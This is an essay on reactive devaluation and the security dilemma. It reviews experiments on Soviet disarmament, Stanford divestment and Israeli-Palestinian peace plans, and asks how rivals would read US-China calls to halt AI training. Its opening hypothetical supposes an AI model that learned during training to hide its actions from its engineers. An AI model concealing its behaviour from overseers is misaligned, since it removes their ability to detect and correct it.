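# Reactive devaluation, the spiral model and the misreading of rivals' proposals for restraint

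## Two reasons a rival's offer to hold back is distrusted

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to judge a proposal worse because an adversary made it. Psychologists study it mostly through experiments on negotiation. Scholars of international relations study a related problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, and each can then mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Both ideas help explain why rivals so often distrust each other's restraint proposals, meaning offers or calls to stop, freeze or cut something both are building. These proposals usually concerned weapons in the twentieth century and may now concern AI systems.

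Suppose the American government tells the Chinese government that a laboratory in California has found a dangerous AI system. During training, the model learned to hide what it was doing from its engineers, and the Americans believe that any system of the same size and design could do the same. They ask China to stop training its largest models now. An urgent request of this kind, from a state or a company, is an emergency halt call. Officials in Beijing have to judge whether the danger is real, but the evidence is on American computers, and a trick could be worded the same way as an honest warning. They also have to judge what the Americans would gain if China stopped. If the Americans are ahead, a halt on both sides keeps them ahead. If the problem has forced them to shut down their own best model, a Chinese halt keeps them from falling behind.

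The two governments are already setting up a line that could carry such a message. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on it in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought this would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). An American official who shares that view can easily explain any Chinese call for a halt as an attempt to gain time because China is behind, and that might be correct even though the danger could still be real.

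### How an offer loses value

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, treated it as one of the barriers that keep opponents from settling a dispute when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose a draft treaty would limit each of two countries to a thousand missiles. A reader in one country thinks the draft fair before knowing who wrote it, then learns that the rival did and thinks it unfair, though its terms are the same.

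Floyd Spence, an American congressman, was unusually frank about the reasoning behind such a drop when he discussed SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. He argued that the Russians would accept only a treaty that served their own best interests, and that such a treaty "cannot be in our best interest". His premise is hard to dispute, but his conclusion follows only if every gain for one side is a loss for the other, an assumption psychologists call a fixed pie. That assumption is false for nuclear arms, because two countries that can destroy each other have at least one interest in common. It would also be false for AI if the danger described in the call for a halt were real and threatened both countries.

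### How a precaution comes to look like a threat

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them must see to their own safety. Each group gathers power because it fears attack. Its neighbours see its power grow and prepare for the worst. Their preparations then give the first group more reason to fear attack, even if nobody wants a war.

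Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, but looked for the cause in the minds of leaders. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and has trouble believing that anyone could honestly think otherwise. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace this to what Butterfield called the "irreducible dilemma", the inability of one set of leaders to enter into the counter-fear of another. Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would ever overcome it. *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* recounts that Herz disagreed and thought leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it, though he later lost faith that American leaders would. If Herz was right, leaders who call for a halt and understand how the call will sound to the rival government can do something about it.

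Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why a state cannot judge a rival's intentions simply by looking at what it is building. The first is that most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, and even purely defensive ones can help an attacker. The administration of George W. Bush said its missile defences were meant to protect against a small attack by Iran or North Korea. Critics, including some in the countries that felt threatened, answered that the same defences could support an American first strike by stopping whatever missiles the victim had left. The second reason is that no government can fully know what another is thinking, and governments make this harder by keeping secrets and sometimes lying. *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'*, published in Current Affairs, illustrates how far such misreading can go with an episode from Ronald Reagan's military build-up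 in the early 1980s, when Soviet observers mistook a NATO exercise for the approach of a real attack.

A proposal to stop building arms is as ambiguous as an arms build-up. A state with a lead can propose a freeze to keep it, and a state that has fallen behind can propose one to gain time, but either could also be sincere. The state receiving the proposal cannot tell from it alone whether its rival is security-seeking, and would prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other side's restraint, or expansionist, and would exploit that restraint if it could.

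Booth and Wheeler divide the listener's problem into a dilemma of interpretation (what are they up to?) and a dilemma of response (what should we do about it?). A mistake in the first carries over into the second. Misplaced suspicion produces hostility that neither side intended, while misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. Their example is the British government of the mid-1930s, which did not know what to make of the new Nazi regime. Confronting Germany might inflame German nationalism, but accepting its new military strength might let Germany gain an advantage. Robert Jervis later developed the two mistakes into the spiral model and the deterrence model, which are rival accounts of how conflicts grow.

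Scholars still dispute how often states are in this position. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. On that view, Washington and Beijing would ordinarily be suspicious of each other's calls for a halt, whoever was in office. Booth and Wheeler describe three schools of thought. One shares Rosato's pessimism, another expects institutions and habits of openness to dampen the competition for a time, and a third considers lasting trust possible in principle.

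### Where the two ideas part

Reactive devaluation concerns the value people put on an offer. It could occur between a landlord and a tenant, with no arms or fear of attack involved. The security dilemma concerns how governments read each other's motives and acts. A new missile base is enough to start one, even if neither side has made an offer.

The remedies also differ. If people dislike a treaty only because of who drafted it, a mediator can present the same text without the drafter's name, and the dislike should go away. But no one can hide who built a missile base or who called for a halt. In those cases the other side needs evidence about motives, and the best evidence is often a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take because it would lose too much.

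Reactive devaluation may lead only to a refusal, but under a security dilemma the other side also treats the refusal as evidence of its rival's intentions. If China keeps training after the United States calls for a halt, officials in Washington may conclude that China means to exploit the pause, and they may then rush to resume American training. A single call for a halt can produce both effects, because a Chinese official who undervalues the terms gives an American official a reason to suspect China's motives.

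### When a lower judgement is reasonable

Such a drop in opinion is not always a bias. A rival tends to offer terms that suit it, so the offer itself is evidence about the terms, at least where the recipient could not fully judge them beforehand. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the correction.

Imagine 100 possible sets of terms for a freeze. Fifty would help both sides (call these mutual) and fifty would help only the rival. The reader cannot tell which kind is on the table, so before anyone makes an offer the chance that the terms are mutual is 50%. Now suppose that the rival would offer mutual terms with probability 0.5 and terms that help only itself with probability 0.8. Of the fifty mutual sets it would offer 25. Of the fifty one-sided sets it would offer 40. That makes 65 sets of terms that the reader might see,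 of which 25 are mutual:

P(mutual, given the offer) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.38

So the offer should lower even an unbiased reader's estimate of the chance from 50% to about 38%. This drop of about 12 points is the reasonable discount, which an unbiased reader makes because a rival chooses what it offers. If a real reader's estimate fell from 50% to 20%, about 12 of the 30 points would be reasonable and about 18 would be bias.

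The discount depends on how selective the rival is. If it offered both kinds of terms equally often, its offer would carry no information, and the chance that the terms were mutual would stay at 50%. If it offered mutual terms with a probability of 0.1 and one-sided terms with a probability of 0.8, that chance would fall to about 11%, and deep suspicion would be justified.

The reasonable discount depends just as much on how well the reader can judge the terms without help. With the original figures of 0.5 and 0.8, a reader who studies the text first and comes away 90% sure that the terms are mutual should drop only to about 85% on learning the rival's name. A reader who can judge the terms fully has no use for the name, so any discount is bias. A short proposal with nothing hidden in it is therefore a better test of bias than a long peace plan full of clauses whose effects even experts dispute.

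Comparisons with a proposal from one's own side need more care, because a friendly name can reasonably make a judgement more favourable. Suppose the reader's own government would offer mutual terms with probability 0.8 and terms that help only the rival with probability 0.2. Its name would raise the reader's estimate of the chance of mutual terms from 50% to 80%. With the rival's name on the same unread text, the estimate would be 38%, so even an unbiased reader would show a gap of 42 points. A large gap between two labels in an experiment therefore does not by itself show that the subjects were unreasonable.

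A rival's call for a halt contains a factual claim about danger as well as a set of terms. If the rival is more likely to make the call when the danger is real than when it isn't, the call should make listeners more worried about the danger, even as it makes them more doubtful that the terms are fair. An official who dismissed both the warning and the terms would be misreading the evidence, even if they were right to distrust the rival.

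### What to ask of each case

Outside a worked example, nobody knows the two probabilities, so the reasonable discount has to be estimated. Three questions help with the estimate, in both laboratory studies and diplomatic episodes.

Experimenters can give two groups an identical text and change only the name on it. Historical cases rarely allow such a clean comparison. When a government turns down a rival's offer after making a similar one itself, the offers usually differ in numbers, timing or inspection, and any of these differences might explain the refusal.

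*Was the suspicion right?* Answering this requires separating what a reader could have known at the time from what came out later. The reader in the worked example who puts the chance at 38% has reasoned correctly even if the terms turn out to be mutual. Butterfield believed that historians could reconstruct the main actors' motives after the fighting ended. Booth and Wheeler think this is too confident, because historians with plenty of documents and no deadline still disagree about the same decisions. In some cases, the answer will remain a matter of degree.

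Sometimes a government rejects a proposal and later accepts it, or one much like it. If the terms improved in the meantime, the reversal is little evidence for or against bias. If the rival let inspectors in or made a sacrifice that a cheat would have avoided, the earlier doubt was at least partly a reasonable response to missing evidence. The case for bias is strongest when the terms and the evidence stayed the same and people accepted the proposal only because someone on their own side had taken it up.

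## The first experiments, on Soviet arms cuts and a university's divestment

In 1986 psychologists from Stanford University, among them Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross, stopped pedestrians in California and described a plan for nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once, then eliminate the rest and their short-range nuclear weapons over roughly the next fifteen years. Some pedestrians heard that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and others that a group of strategy analysts had written it. The interviewers then asked which country, if either, the plan would favour.

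The interviewers changed only the name attached to the plan. Ross reports that 90% of the people who heard it attributed to Reagan thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

Writers usually quote these percentages without saying how many people were surveyed. If only 25 people had heard each name, the 36-point gap between the analysts and Gorbachev would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The ten-point gap between Reagan and the analysts would need about a hundred people under each name to be distinguishable from chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that Gorbachev's name hurt the plan, but weak evidence that Reagan's name helped it.

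Gorbachev had actually made this proposal shortly before, so the researchers counted only people who said they were hearing of it for the first time. This sensible precaution may have made the groups less alike. A pedestrian who followed the news would recognise the plan more easily with Gorbachev's name on it than with Reagan's, so the researchers may have excluded more of the well-informed people from the Gorbachev group. If those people also tended to think the plan fair, their absence explains some of the gap.

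### Were the pedestrians being sensible?

A pedestrian had some reason to treat Gorbachev's name as information. The plan called for the same cuts by both countries, but the same cuts can have unequal effects. The Soviet Union and its allies had larger armies in Europe, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Even someone who knew nothing about tanks and troops could suspect a catch like this in an offer from Moscow. Arms-control experts could assess the military balance themselves, so a 36-point gap among them would be much stronger evidence of bias.

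Unbiased readers would have to be very suspicious of Gorbachev to produce the drop from 80 to 44 percent. A rough estimate treats the percentages as how sure a typical pedestrian was that the plan was fair to the United States. The odds that it was fair are then 4 to 1 for the analysts' version and about 0.8 to 1 for Gorbachev's. By Bayes's rule, his name should lower the odds that much only if he was about five times as likely to propose a plan that hurt the United States as to propose a fair one. Many Americans in 1986 may have believed something close to that, but the interviewers did not measure whether their respondents believed it or had good grounds for it.

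But the percentages are shares of people, and these can change much more than any one person's opinion. If every pedestrian calls a plan fair when they are more than 50% sure that it is, and all of them are 55% sure when they hear it from the analysts, all of them will call it fair. Suppose they also assume, as in the previous section's worked example, that a rival offers fair terms with a probability of 0.5 and one-sided terms with a probability of 0.8. Gorbachev's name would then lower each pedestrian's estimate from 55% to about 43%. Nobody would call the plan fair, so a reasonable discount of 12 points would have produced a gap of 100 points in the survey.

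Real pedestrians differ from one another far more than the ones in this example, so nothing this extreme happened in California. But the example shows that we can't infer the amount of bias from the gap between 80% and 44%. The survey would have been more useful for estimating bias if the interviewers had asked how sure people were, and how likely they thought Gorbachev was to make a fair offer in the first place.

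### The two divestment plans

The same researchers also studied a dispute at their own university, Stanford. Many students wanted the university to sell all its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, as a protest against apartheid. The university said it also opposed apartheid but had to protect the value of its investments. The researchers gave students a booklet that described the dispute and two possible compromises.

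Under a plan called Specific Divestment, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the Deadline plan, a committee of students and trustees would monitor events for two years, and the university would then sell everything if the committee was not satisfied with the progress made in dismantling apartheid. One version of the booklet announced that the university was about to adopt Specific Divestment and another that it was about to adopt the Deadline plan. A third gave no sign that it would soon adopt either. All the students read the terms of both plans and then judged which was the bigger concession. Ross gives these results:

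| What the university was about to adopt, according to the booklet | Students who ranked Specific Divestment as the bigger concession |
|---|---|
| The Deadline plan | 85% |
| Neither plan | 69% |
| Specific Divestment | 40% |

Each plan looked smaller to students when the university was about to adopt it. This design has an advantage over the street survey because the university is the other party in every version of the booklet, and only the plan it chooses changes. General hostility toward the trustees was the same in all three groups, so it cannot explain the differences.

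The choice is itself evidence about the plans, however. A university that wants to give up as little as possible will pick the cheaper compromise, and "concession" is a word for what somebody gives up. Take a student who starts out 69% sure that Specific Divestment is the bigger concession, and who thinks that the university would choose the smaller concession three times out of four. On learning that it had chosen the Deadline plan, the student should become surer that Specific Divestment is the bigger one:

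P(Specific is bigger, given that the university chose Deadline) = (0.69 × 0.75) / (0.69 × 0.75 + 0.31 × 0.25) ≈ 0.87

If the university had chosen Specific Divestment instead, the estimate should fall:

P(Specific is bigger, given that the university chose Specific) = (0.69 × 0.25) / (0.69 × 0.25 + 0.31 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43

The experiment found 85% and 40%. If the students shared one ordinary belief about the university and had no bias, the expected figures would be within three points of both results. This doesn't prove that they reasoned that way, since the table again counts people, not how certain they were. But the result, often used as a textbook case of irrationality, is about what one would expect from sensible people answering the question they were asked.

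Asking the students which plan would do more against apartheid would have made a harder test. The cost to the university would have mattered much less, because they had both texts in front of them. Even then, they could not have told from the booklet how many shares the university held in companies that supplied the South African police. If it held hardly any, Specific Divestment was a small gesture, and the university's readiness to adopt it was a clue that this was so. Nor could they have known whether a committee that included trustees would ever declare itself dissatisfied, which the Deadline plan depended on.

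The experiment also had no version in which a friendly group, such as the student government, chose the Deadline plan. If students had still marked the plan down in that version, the cause would be something about plans that have already been chosen, regardless of who chose them. Without that comparison, the study is evidence that people rate an offer lower when an opponent makes it, but not that they do so *because* the maker is an opponent, which is what reactive devaluation means.

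The researchers later repeated the test on a real decision. They learned of the university's plan before the public announcement and asked students to rate it while it was still one possibility among several. After the university announced the plan as its policy, they asked for ratings again, and students rated it lower.

This answers the complaint that the booklets described an imaginary decision, but a real announcement does more than attach a name to a plan. In the meantime, students may have talked to activists and read criticism in the campus newspaper. More importantly, before the trustees decide, partial divestment can look like a step towards the full divestment that many students wanted, but once the trustees have chosen it, it may be all that the students will get. A student who rates it lower for that reason is responding to a real change in the situation.

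### Why an offer might lose value

*Inference about motives* is the mechanism in the calculations above. People ask why the other side would make this offer and conclude, as Congressman Spence did about the SALT treaty, that it must suit the other side. It is reasonable to value the offer somewhat less for this reason, and only a drop beyond that is bias.

In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people want an option more when someone takes away their freedom to choose it, and called this reactance. A student who hears that the university has chosen the Deadline plan may want Specific Divestment more because it is no longer available. This could happen even if the student had no opinion about the trustees' motives. A related idea is that once an opponent has offered something, people treat it as already theirs and start to look at what they haven't yet got.

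People may keep the same standards but understand a proposal differently depending on who made it. The psychologist Solomon Asch had earlier studied how people interpreted the remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Readers who thought Thomas Jefferson had written it pictured healthy political agitation, while those who thought Lenin had written it pictured a bloody revolution. A clause such as "if the committee is not satisfied" can also be read in two ways. A student who trusts the trustees reads it as a threat to the South African government, and one who doesn't reads it as a loophole. Letting the source affect the reading can also be reasonable, because the party that wrote a vague clause may be the one that applies it.

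Fritz Heider's theory of cognitive balance held that people are uncomfortable liking something that comes from someone they dislike. They can remove the discomfort by liking a rival's proposal less. This is the hardest of the mechanisms to defend as good reasoning, because readers let their dislike of the author spread to the proposal without learning anything about its terms.

Psychologists have proposed two further causes, loss aversion and naive realism. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It makes any exchange of concessions harder, because each side feels what it gives up more than what it gets. But the United States would give up the same missiles whether the plan was Reagan's or Gorbachev's, so loss aversion cannot by itself explain why the name changed pedestrians' judgments. Naive realism is the conviction that one sees the world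 as it is and that people who disagree must be ignorant or biased. It mainly affects what people infer about the proposer's motives. An American who believes that Gorbachev sees everything through Soviet eyes will conclude that his idea of a fair plan favours the Soviet Union.

The two experiments divide these mechanisms only in part:

| Mechanism | Could it lower ratings in the street survey? | Could it do so in the divestment booklets? | A test that would isolate it |
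|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about motives | Yes | Yes | Let a coin toss pick the plan; the effect should disappear |
| Wanting what is withheld | No, because interviewers described only one plan | Yes | Let a coin toss pick the plan; the effect should remain |
| Changed reading of the terms | Yes | Yes | Ask people what each clause means, or use a plan with a single number in it |
| Consistency between author and text | Yes | Yes, if students link the chosen plan with the trustees | Tell people that the adversary merely read out a plan drawn by lot |

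Reactance cannot fully explain reactive devaluation, because nobody had withheld an alternative from the pedestrians in the street survey, and attributing the proposal to Gorbachev still greatly reduced their support for it. The answers in the booklets may reflect reactance, but they could also reflect inferences about motives. Choosing the plan by coin toss would separate the two explanations, since a coin has no motives but the toss still makes one plan unavailable.

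When governments propose restraint to each other, the remedy for reactive devaluation depends on its cause. A costly signal can ease doubts about motives, and a more precise text should help if the problem is vague wording. Neither would do much to persuade an official who simply dislikes the idea of agreeing with the other side.

### How far the results carry

The people in these studies were pedestrians in one part of California and students at one university. None of them had any power over nuclear weapons, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A government official who rejects a fair disarmament plan may suffer for the mistake, and so has a reason to read the plan more carefully. But the official may also suffer for accepting a bad plan or being seen to agree with an enemy, so it isn't obvious that real stakes would make the effect smaller.

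The publication record is also thin. The main paper, by Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross, was still under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1991, and for many years other scholars cited it as an unpublished manuscript. The figures became famous through summaries that Ross wrote for books and journals on negotiation. Those summaries give three percentages, but a sceptical reader would also want the full questionnaire, the number of people left out of each group and any results that did not fit. The experiments were also done before psychologists commonly registered their predictions in advance.

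Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, later ran experiments on whether reactive devaluation could hinder the settlement of lawsuits. Lawsuits are useful for separating bias from inference because a settlement offer is often just a sum of money, and $20,000 is worth the same whoever pays it, which leaves little room to reinterpret the terms. The plaintiff can still draw inferences about the defendant's motives, though. A defendant who offers $20,000 may be afraid of losing much more in court, so a plaintiff who rejects the offer may have drawn a sound conclusion from it.

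The closest successor to the street survey came 36 years later. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on tendencies that could push foreign policy towards conflict, including reactive devaluation. Participants judged the same proposal, attributed to different authors. Some decided alone, and others discussed it in online chatrooms, either as equals or as advisers to a leader who had the final say. Individuals again showed the effect, and neither kind of group discussion reduced it significantly.

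This partly answers the worry about lone pedestrians, because governments usually decide in groups. It also makes it unlikely that the 1986 result was a chance finding from one street in California. It is weaker evidence on whether people were being unreasonable. If every member of a group makes the same sensible inference from a rival's name, discussion need not remove it. The experiment would be stronger evidence of bias if members had pooled real knowledge of the terms and still discounted the proposal as much as before.

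Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, then gave the same three tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answered as simulated survey respondents with particular backgrounds and opinions. The simulated individuals matched the human pattern in all three tasks, and the simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. These results do not replace tests on new human participants. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may well include accounts of reactive devaluation, so it can reproduce a well-known result without adding evidence that people behave that way.

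## Israeli and Palestinian peace plans under the other side's name

Californians who misjudged a Soviet disarmament plan in 1986 lost nothing, but Israelis have much more at stake when they judge a peace plan, and most already have firm opinions about the conflict. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran three studies to test whether the name of a plan's author still mattered under these conditions.

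In the first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that Israelis had written. The researchers told some that it came from their own government and others that it came from the Palestinians. Those who thought it was Palestinian rated it lower.

Lee Ross worked on both this research and the 1986 survey. In a lecture summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, he said that Israelis liked a Palestinian plan attributed to Israel more than an Israeli plan attributed to the Palestinians. Ross asked what chance the enemy's real plan has if people dislike their own side's plan when it seems to come from the enemy.

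The comparison is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it sounds. The name attached to a plan affected readers' judgments more than the terms did, but if the two plans were much alike, even a small effect of the name could produce that result. The researchers also misled readers about who wrote the plans, so even someone who reasoned sensibly from the name would be wrong about the plan.

The most useful figures come from a later project that was mainly about language. Grant and colleagues (2022), in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*, showed 307 Jewish Israelis a short plan for security cooperation. Palestinian security forces would confiscate illegal weapons and act against people engaged in terror, while Israel would not deport Palestinians or demolish their homes as punishment. The heading named either an Israeli or a Palestinian delegation as the author, and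 the readers gave ratings from 1 to 9:

| Average rating | Israeli delegation | Palestinian delegation |
|---|---|---|
| How good the plan is for Israel | 5.78 | 5.09 |
| How good the plan is for the Palestinians | 5.59 | 6.74 |
| Opinion of the delegation itself | about 6.3 | about 4.5 |

Readers saw the plan as almost even-handed when it carried the Israeli name, but as favouring the Palestinians by more than a point and a half when the same text carried the Palestinian name. The Palestinian name lowered their opinion of the delegation by about 1.8 points, but lowered their rating of what the plan offered Israel by only 0.7. They seem to have judged the text partly on its merits, even though they distrusted the people who had supposedly written it.

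Some of that 0.7 may be a reasonable discount, but an unbiased Israeli reader also has some reason to think the plan *better* for Israel when Palestinians propose it. Much of the plan consists of Palestinian promises. A Palestinian delegation that proposes to disarm militants is offering to do it, whereas an Israeli delegation that writes the same clause is only asking for it. This difference would not matter to a reader who considered Palestinian promises worthless, but for others it would offset at least part of the usual suspicion about a rival's offer.

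### When the adversary is one's own government

In their second study, Maoz and colleagues gave a Palestinian plan to Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel. Each group thought less of the plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side, and the effect was similar in both groups. So the tendency is not limited to Israeli Jews or to the stronger party in a conflict.

The researchers also compared Jewish hawks, who generally oppose giving up territory and rely on military strength, with Jewish doves, who are more willing to trade land for peace. When a proposal was attributed to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks both saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

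The hawks and the Arabs therefore both thought the government's proposal was bad, but the hawks thought it favoured the Arabs and the Arabs thought it favoured the Jews. At least one group was wrong, unless they judged the proposal by very different hopes.

A hawk's suspicion of a dovish government can still be reasonable. He expects such a government to concede more than he would, so he has some reason to discount a plan it proposes, just as an American could have had reason to discount a proposal from Gorbachev.

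An adversary in this sense, then, is anyone whose aims differ from the reader's, which can include the reader's own leaders. A government that tries to rescue a rival's proposal by adopting it will reassure its supporters but may put off its opponents at home. If an American president took up a Chinese call to halt AI training, some Americans would trust the idea less because the president backed it.

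Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that left-wing and right-wing readers responded to the author's name in much the same way. However, the heading on their plan mentioned only an "Israeli delegation", so right-wing readers could imagine negotiators from their own camp. Maoz and colleagues had named a government that hawks opposed, so the two results are compatible.

### How the wording and the language matter

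The third study examined whether people understand a plan's terms differently depending on who proposed it. For example, the Chicago plan says that Israel will provide "supportive measures" while the Palestinians stop the violence. Readers may take this to mean some training and equipment for the Palestinian police if they think Israelis wrote it, or the release of prisoners if they think Palestinians did.

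*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) cites the work of Maoz and colleagues as evidence that the author's name can matter even when readers have a detailed description of the proposal. Vague wording therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect. A detailed plan can state exactly which weapons the police must confiscate, but readers still have to guess whether the police will do it.

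Grant and colleagues also varied the language in their first experiment. Half of the readers saw the plan and all the questions in Hebrew, their native language, and half saw them in English, their second language. The plan's average rating for Israel was 5.93 in Hebrew and 4.86 in English, so the language made more difference than the author. The Palestinian version in Hebrew scored higher than the Israeli version in English, 5.57 against 5.19, though a gap that small between groups of 84 and 71 people could easily be chance.

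Two larger experiments used only the Palestinian version. Reading the plan in English lowered its rating by 0.49 points in the first (411 participants) and by 0.65 points in the second (404 participants). Reading a plan in a foreign language therefore seems to lower its rating nearly as much as attributing it to an enemy does.

Hebrew helped the plan just as much when the author was an Israeli delegation as when it was a Palestinian one, so the Israeli readers were probably not responding to Hebrew as a courtesy from the Palestinians. They also didn't simply give lower marks to everything in English, because their ratings of how good the plan was for the Palestinians were about the same whichever language they read.

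In the last experiment, people who read the plan in English reported more hatred than those who read it in Hebrew (3.17 against 2.63) and less sympathy (3.91 against 4.37). Grant and colleagues think these feelings partly explain the lower rating. They suggest, but did not test, that the extra effort of reading a foreign language may cause the feelings. The feelings and the ratings also came from the same questionnaire, so some people may have reported more hatred because they already disliked the plan.

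The language result is in one way better evidence of bias than the result for names. The experimenters assigned the language at random and kept the terms the same, so readers could not infer from it whom the terms were likely to favour, as they could to some extent from a rival's name. Careful readers might be a little warier of a text in their weaker language because they could miss something, but that would not explain why only the rating for their own side fell. Any message between Washington and Beijing will need translating, and a translation takes very little effort compared with most ways of winning trust.

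### What people infer from the other side's reaction

An offer can also lose value once the other side accepts it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006), Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had proposed. In one version the Palestinians had rejected it, and in another they had accepted it. Readers thought better of the concession when the Palestinians had rejected it.

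Israel was the author in both versions, so dislike of the author cannot explain the difference. The readers may have reasoned like a seller who names a price, hears an immediate yes and wonders whether it was too low. That suspicion is reasonable, but a rejected concession achieves nothing, so readers who wanted the concession to bring peace closer should also have counted the rejection against it.

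Only the doves responded to the news in this way. Hawks gave much the same rating whatever the Palestinians had done, perhaps because they opposed the concession anyway. Doves were willing to concede something, so they had more reason to use the Palestinians' opinion to judge whether this was too much. The people most open to a compromise may therefore be the most likely to stop supporting it when the other side welcomes it.

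In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both rated 55 of 256 possible deals, about a fifth, as better than the status quo. Taking the other side's approval as bad news is therefore a mistake, because it assumes that one side can gain only if the other loses. An Israeli who doubts that a given plan would help both peoples will usually be right, but one who takes Palestinian approval as proof of a bad deal will reject even the plans that would benefit both.

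Malhotra and Ginges thought that people might also have a reason to welcome the other side's approval. A one-sided agreement is worth little if the losing side will not carry it out. In the spring of 2006 they had interviewers telephone 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a plan for two states that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. The interviewers asked each person to imagine that recent polls had shown a certain level of support for the accords among Israelis and among Palestinians. They then asked how the person would vote. The table gives the percentage who would vote yes:

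| Imagined poll of Israelis | Most Palestinians support | No Palestinian poll | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most support | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No poll | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most oppose | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Palestinian support for the accords had no clear effect on how Israelis would vote, though Malhotra and Ginges had expected it to make them less likely to vote yes. On average, 48% would vote yes if most Palestinians supported the accords and 52% if most opposed them. Whether the two publics agreed seemed to matter more. When polls showed majorities on both sides supporting the accords or both opposing them, or when there was no poll of either side, 55% would vote yes, compared with 46% otherwise. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and it no longer predicted the vote once Malhotra and Ginges controlled for how likely people thought it was that both sides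 would carry out the accords.

Most of the nine-point gap comes from the bottom row of the table, where most Israelis opposed the accords. In that row, 52% of participants would vote yes if most Palestinians also opposed them, compared with 33% in the other two cases combined. In the rows above, the balanced case was ahead by only about three and six points. It is odd that the strongest evidence for the theory comes from the bottom row, since an agreement that both publics reject would seem the hardest to carry out.

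The news experiment suggests another explanation, that Palestinian opposition reassured Israelis that the accords were not too generous. Bland and Ross (2008) offer a third in *Relational Barriers*, based on their work with people on both sides of the Northern Ireland and Israeli-Palestinian conflicts. They concluded that people will accept painful losses only if they can see that the other side's losses are real too. On that view, a government calling for restraint would do better to be open about what it will lose than to present the deal as a triumph.

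The results also do not show that Israelis were indifferent to Palestinian support, because the imagined polls hardly changed what people believed. On a seven-point scale, agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords averaged 3.5 among those asked to imagine a supportive majority and 3.0 among those asked to imagine an opposed one. Such a small difference in belief is unlikely to change a vote. The study also concerned who supported an agreement, not who proposed it, so it does not contradict the first result of Maoz and colleagues.

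### Outsiders and revised offers

After the Oslo Accords of 1993, Israeli newspapers reported several American appeals for Israeli concessions. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (Maoz, 1999) compared Israeli Jews' reactions to the same appeal from an American and from a Palestinian source. Reactions were more favourable when the source was American, and the size of the difference depended on whether the respondents were hawks or doves.

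The experiment compared only these two sources and had no version that named nobody, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from goodwill towards the United States and how much from distrust of the Palestinians. The United States was also Israel's ally, and Palestinians might have heard the same appeal differently. Bland and Ross warn that the weaker side in a conflict tends to respond coolly to proposals from a powerful outsider and to one-sided concessions from the stronger party, even when they would improve on the status quo, because accepting them can feel humiliating. A go-between therefore has to be acceptable to both sides, and a close ally of one of them often won't be.

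Ross also tried changing how a negotiator presents an offer. In one version, the negotiator listened to the other party's argument and then handed over a prepared proposal. In the other, the negotiator claimed to have brought a different proposal and to want to change it after hearing the discussion, then handed over the same text. Agreement was much more likely in the second version. A proposal changed after listening looks less like a trap prepared in advance. Ross's negotiator was only pretending, and a government caught doing the same might permanently lose the other side's trust. It could get the same benefit honestly by leaving part of its first offer open.

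### The size of the effect

Percentages from a street survey can be roughly compared with ratings on a nine-point scale by expressing both in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. In the Chicago experiment, attributing the plan to the Palestinians lowered its rating for Israel by 0.69 points, or about a third of a standard deviation.

The interviewers in California had asked which country the plan would favour. The nearest Israeli equivalent is the difference between each reader's ratings for Israel and for the Palestinians. Changing the name on the plan shifted that difference by 1.84 points, probably between 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, depending on how closely the two ratings were correlated.

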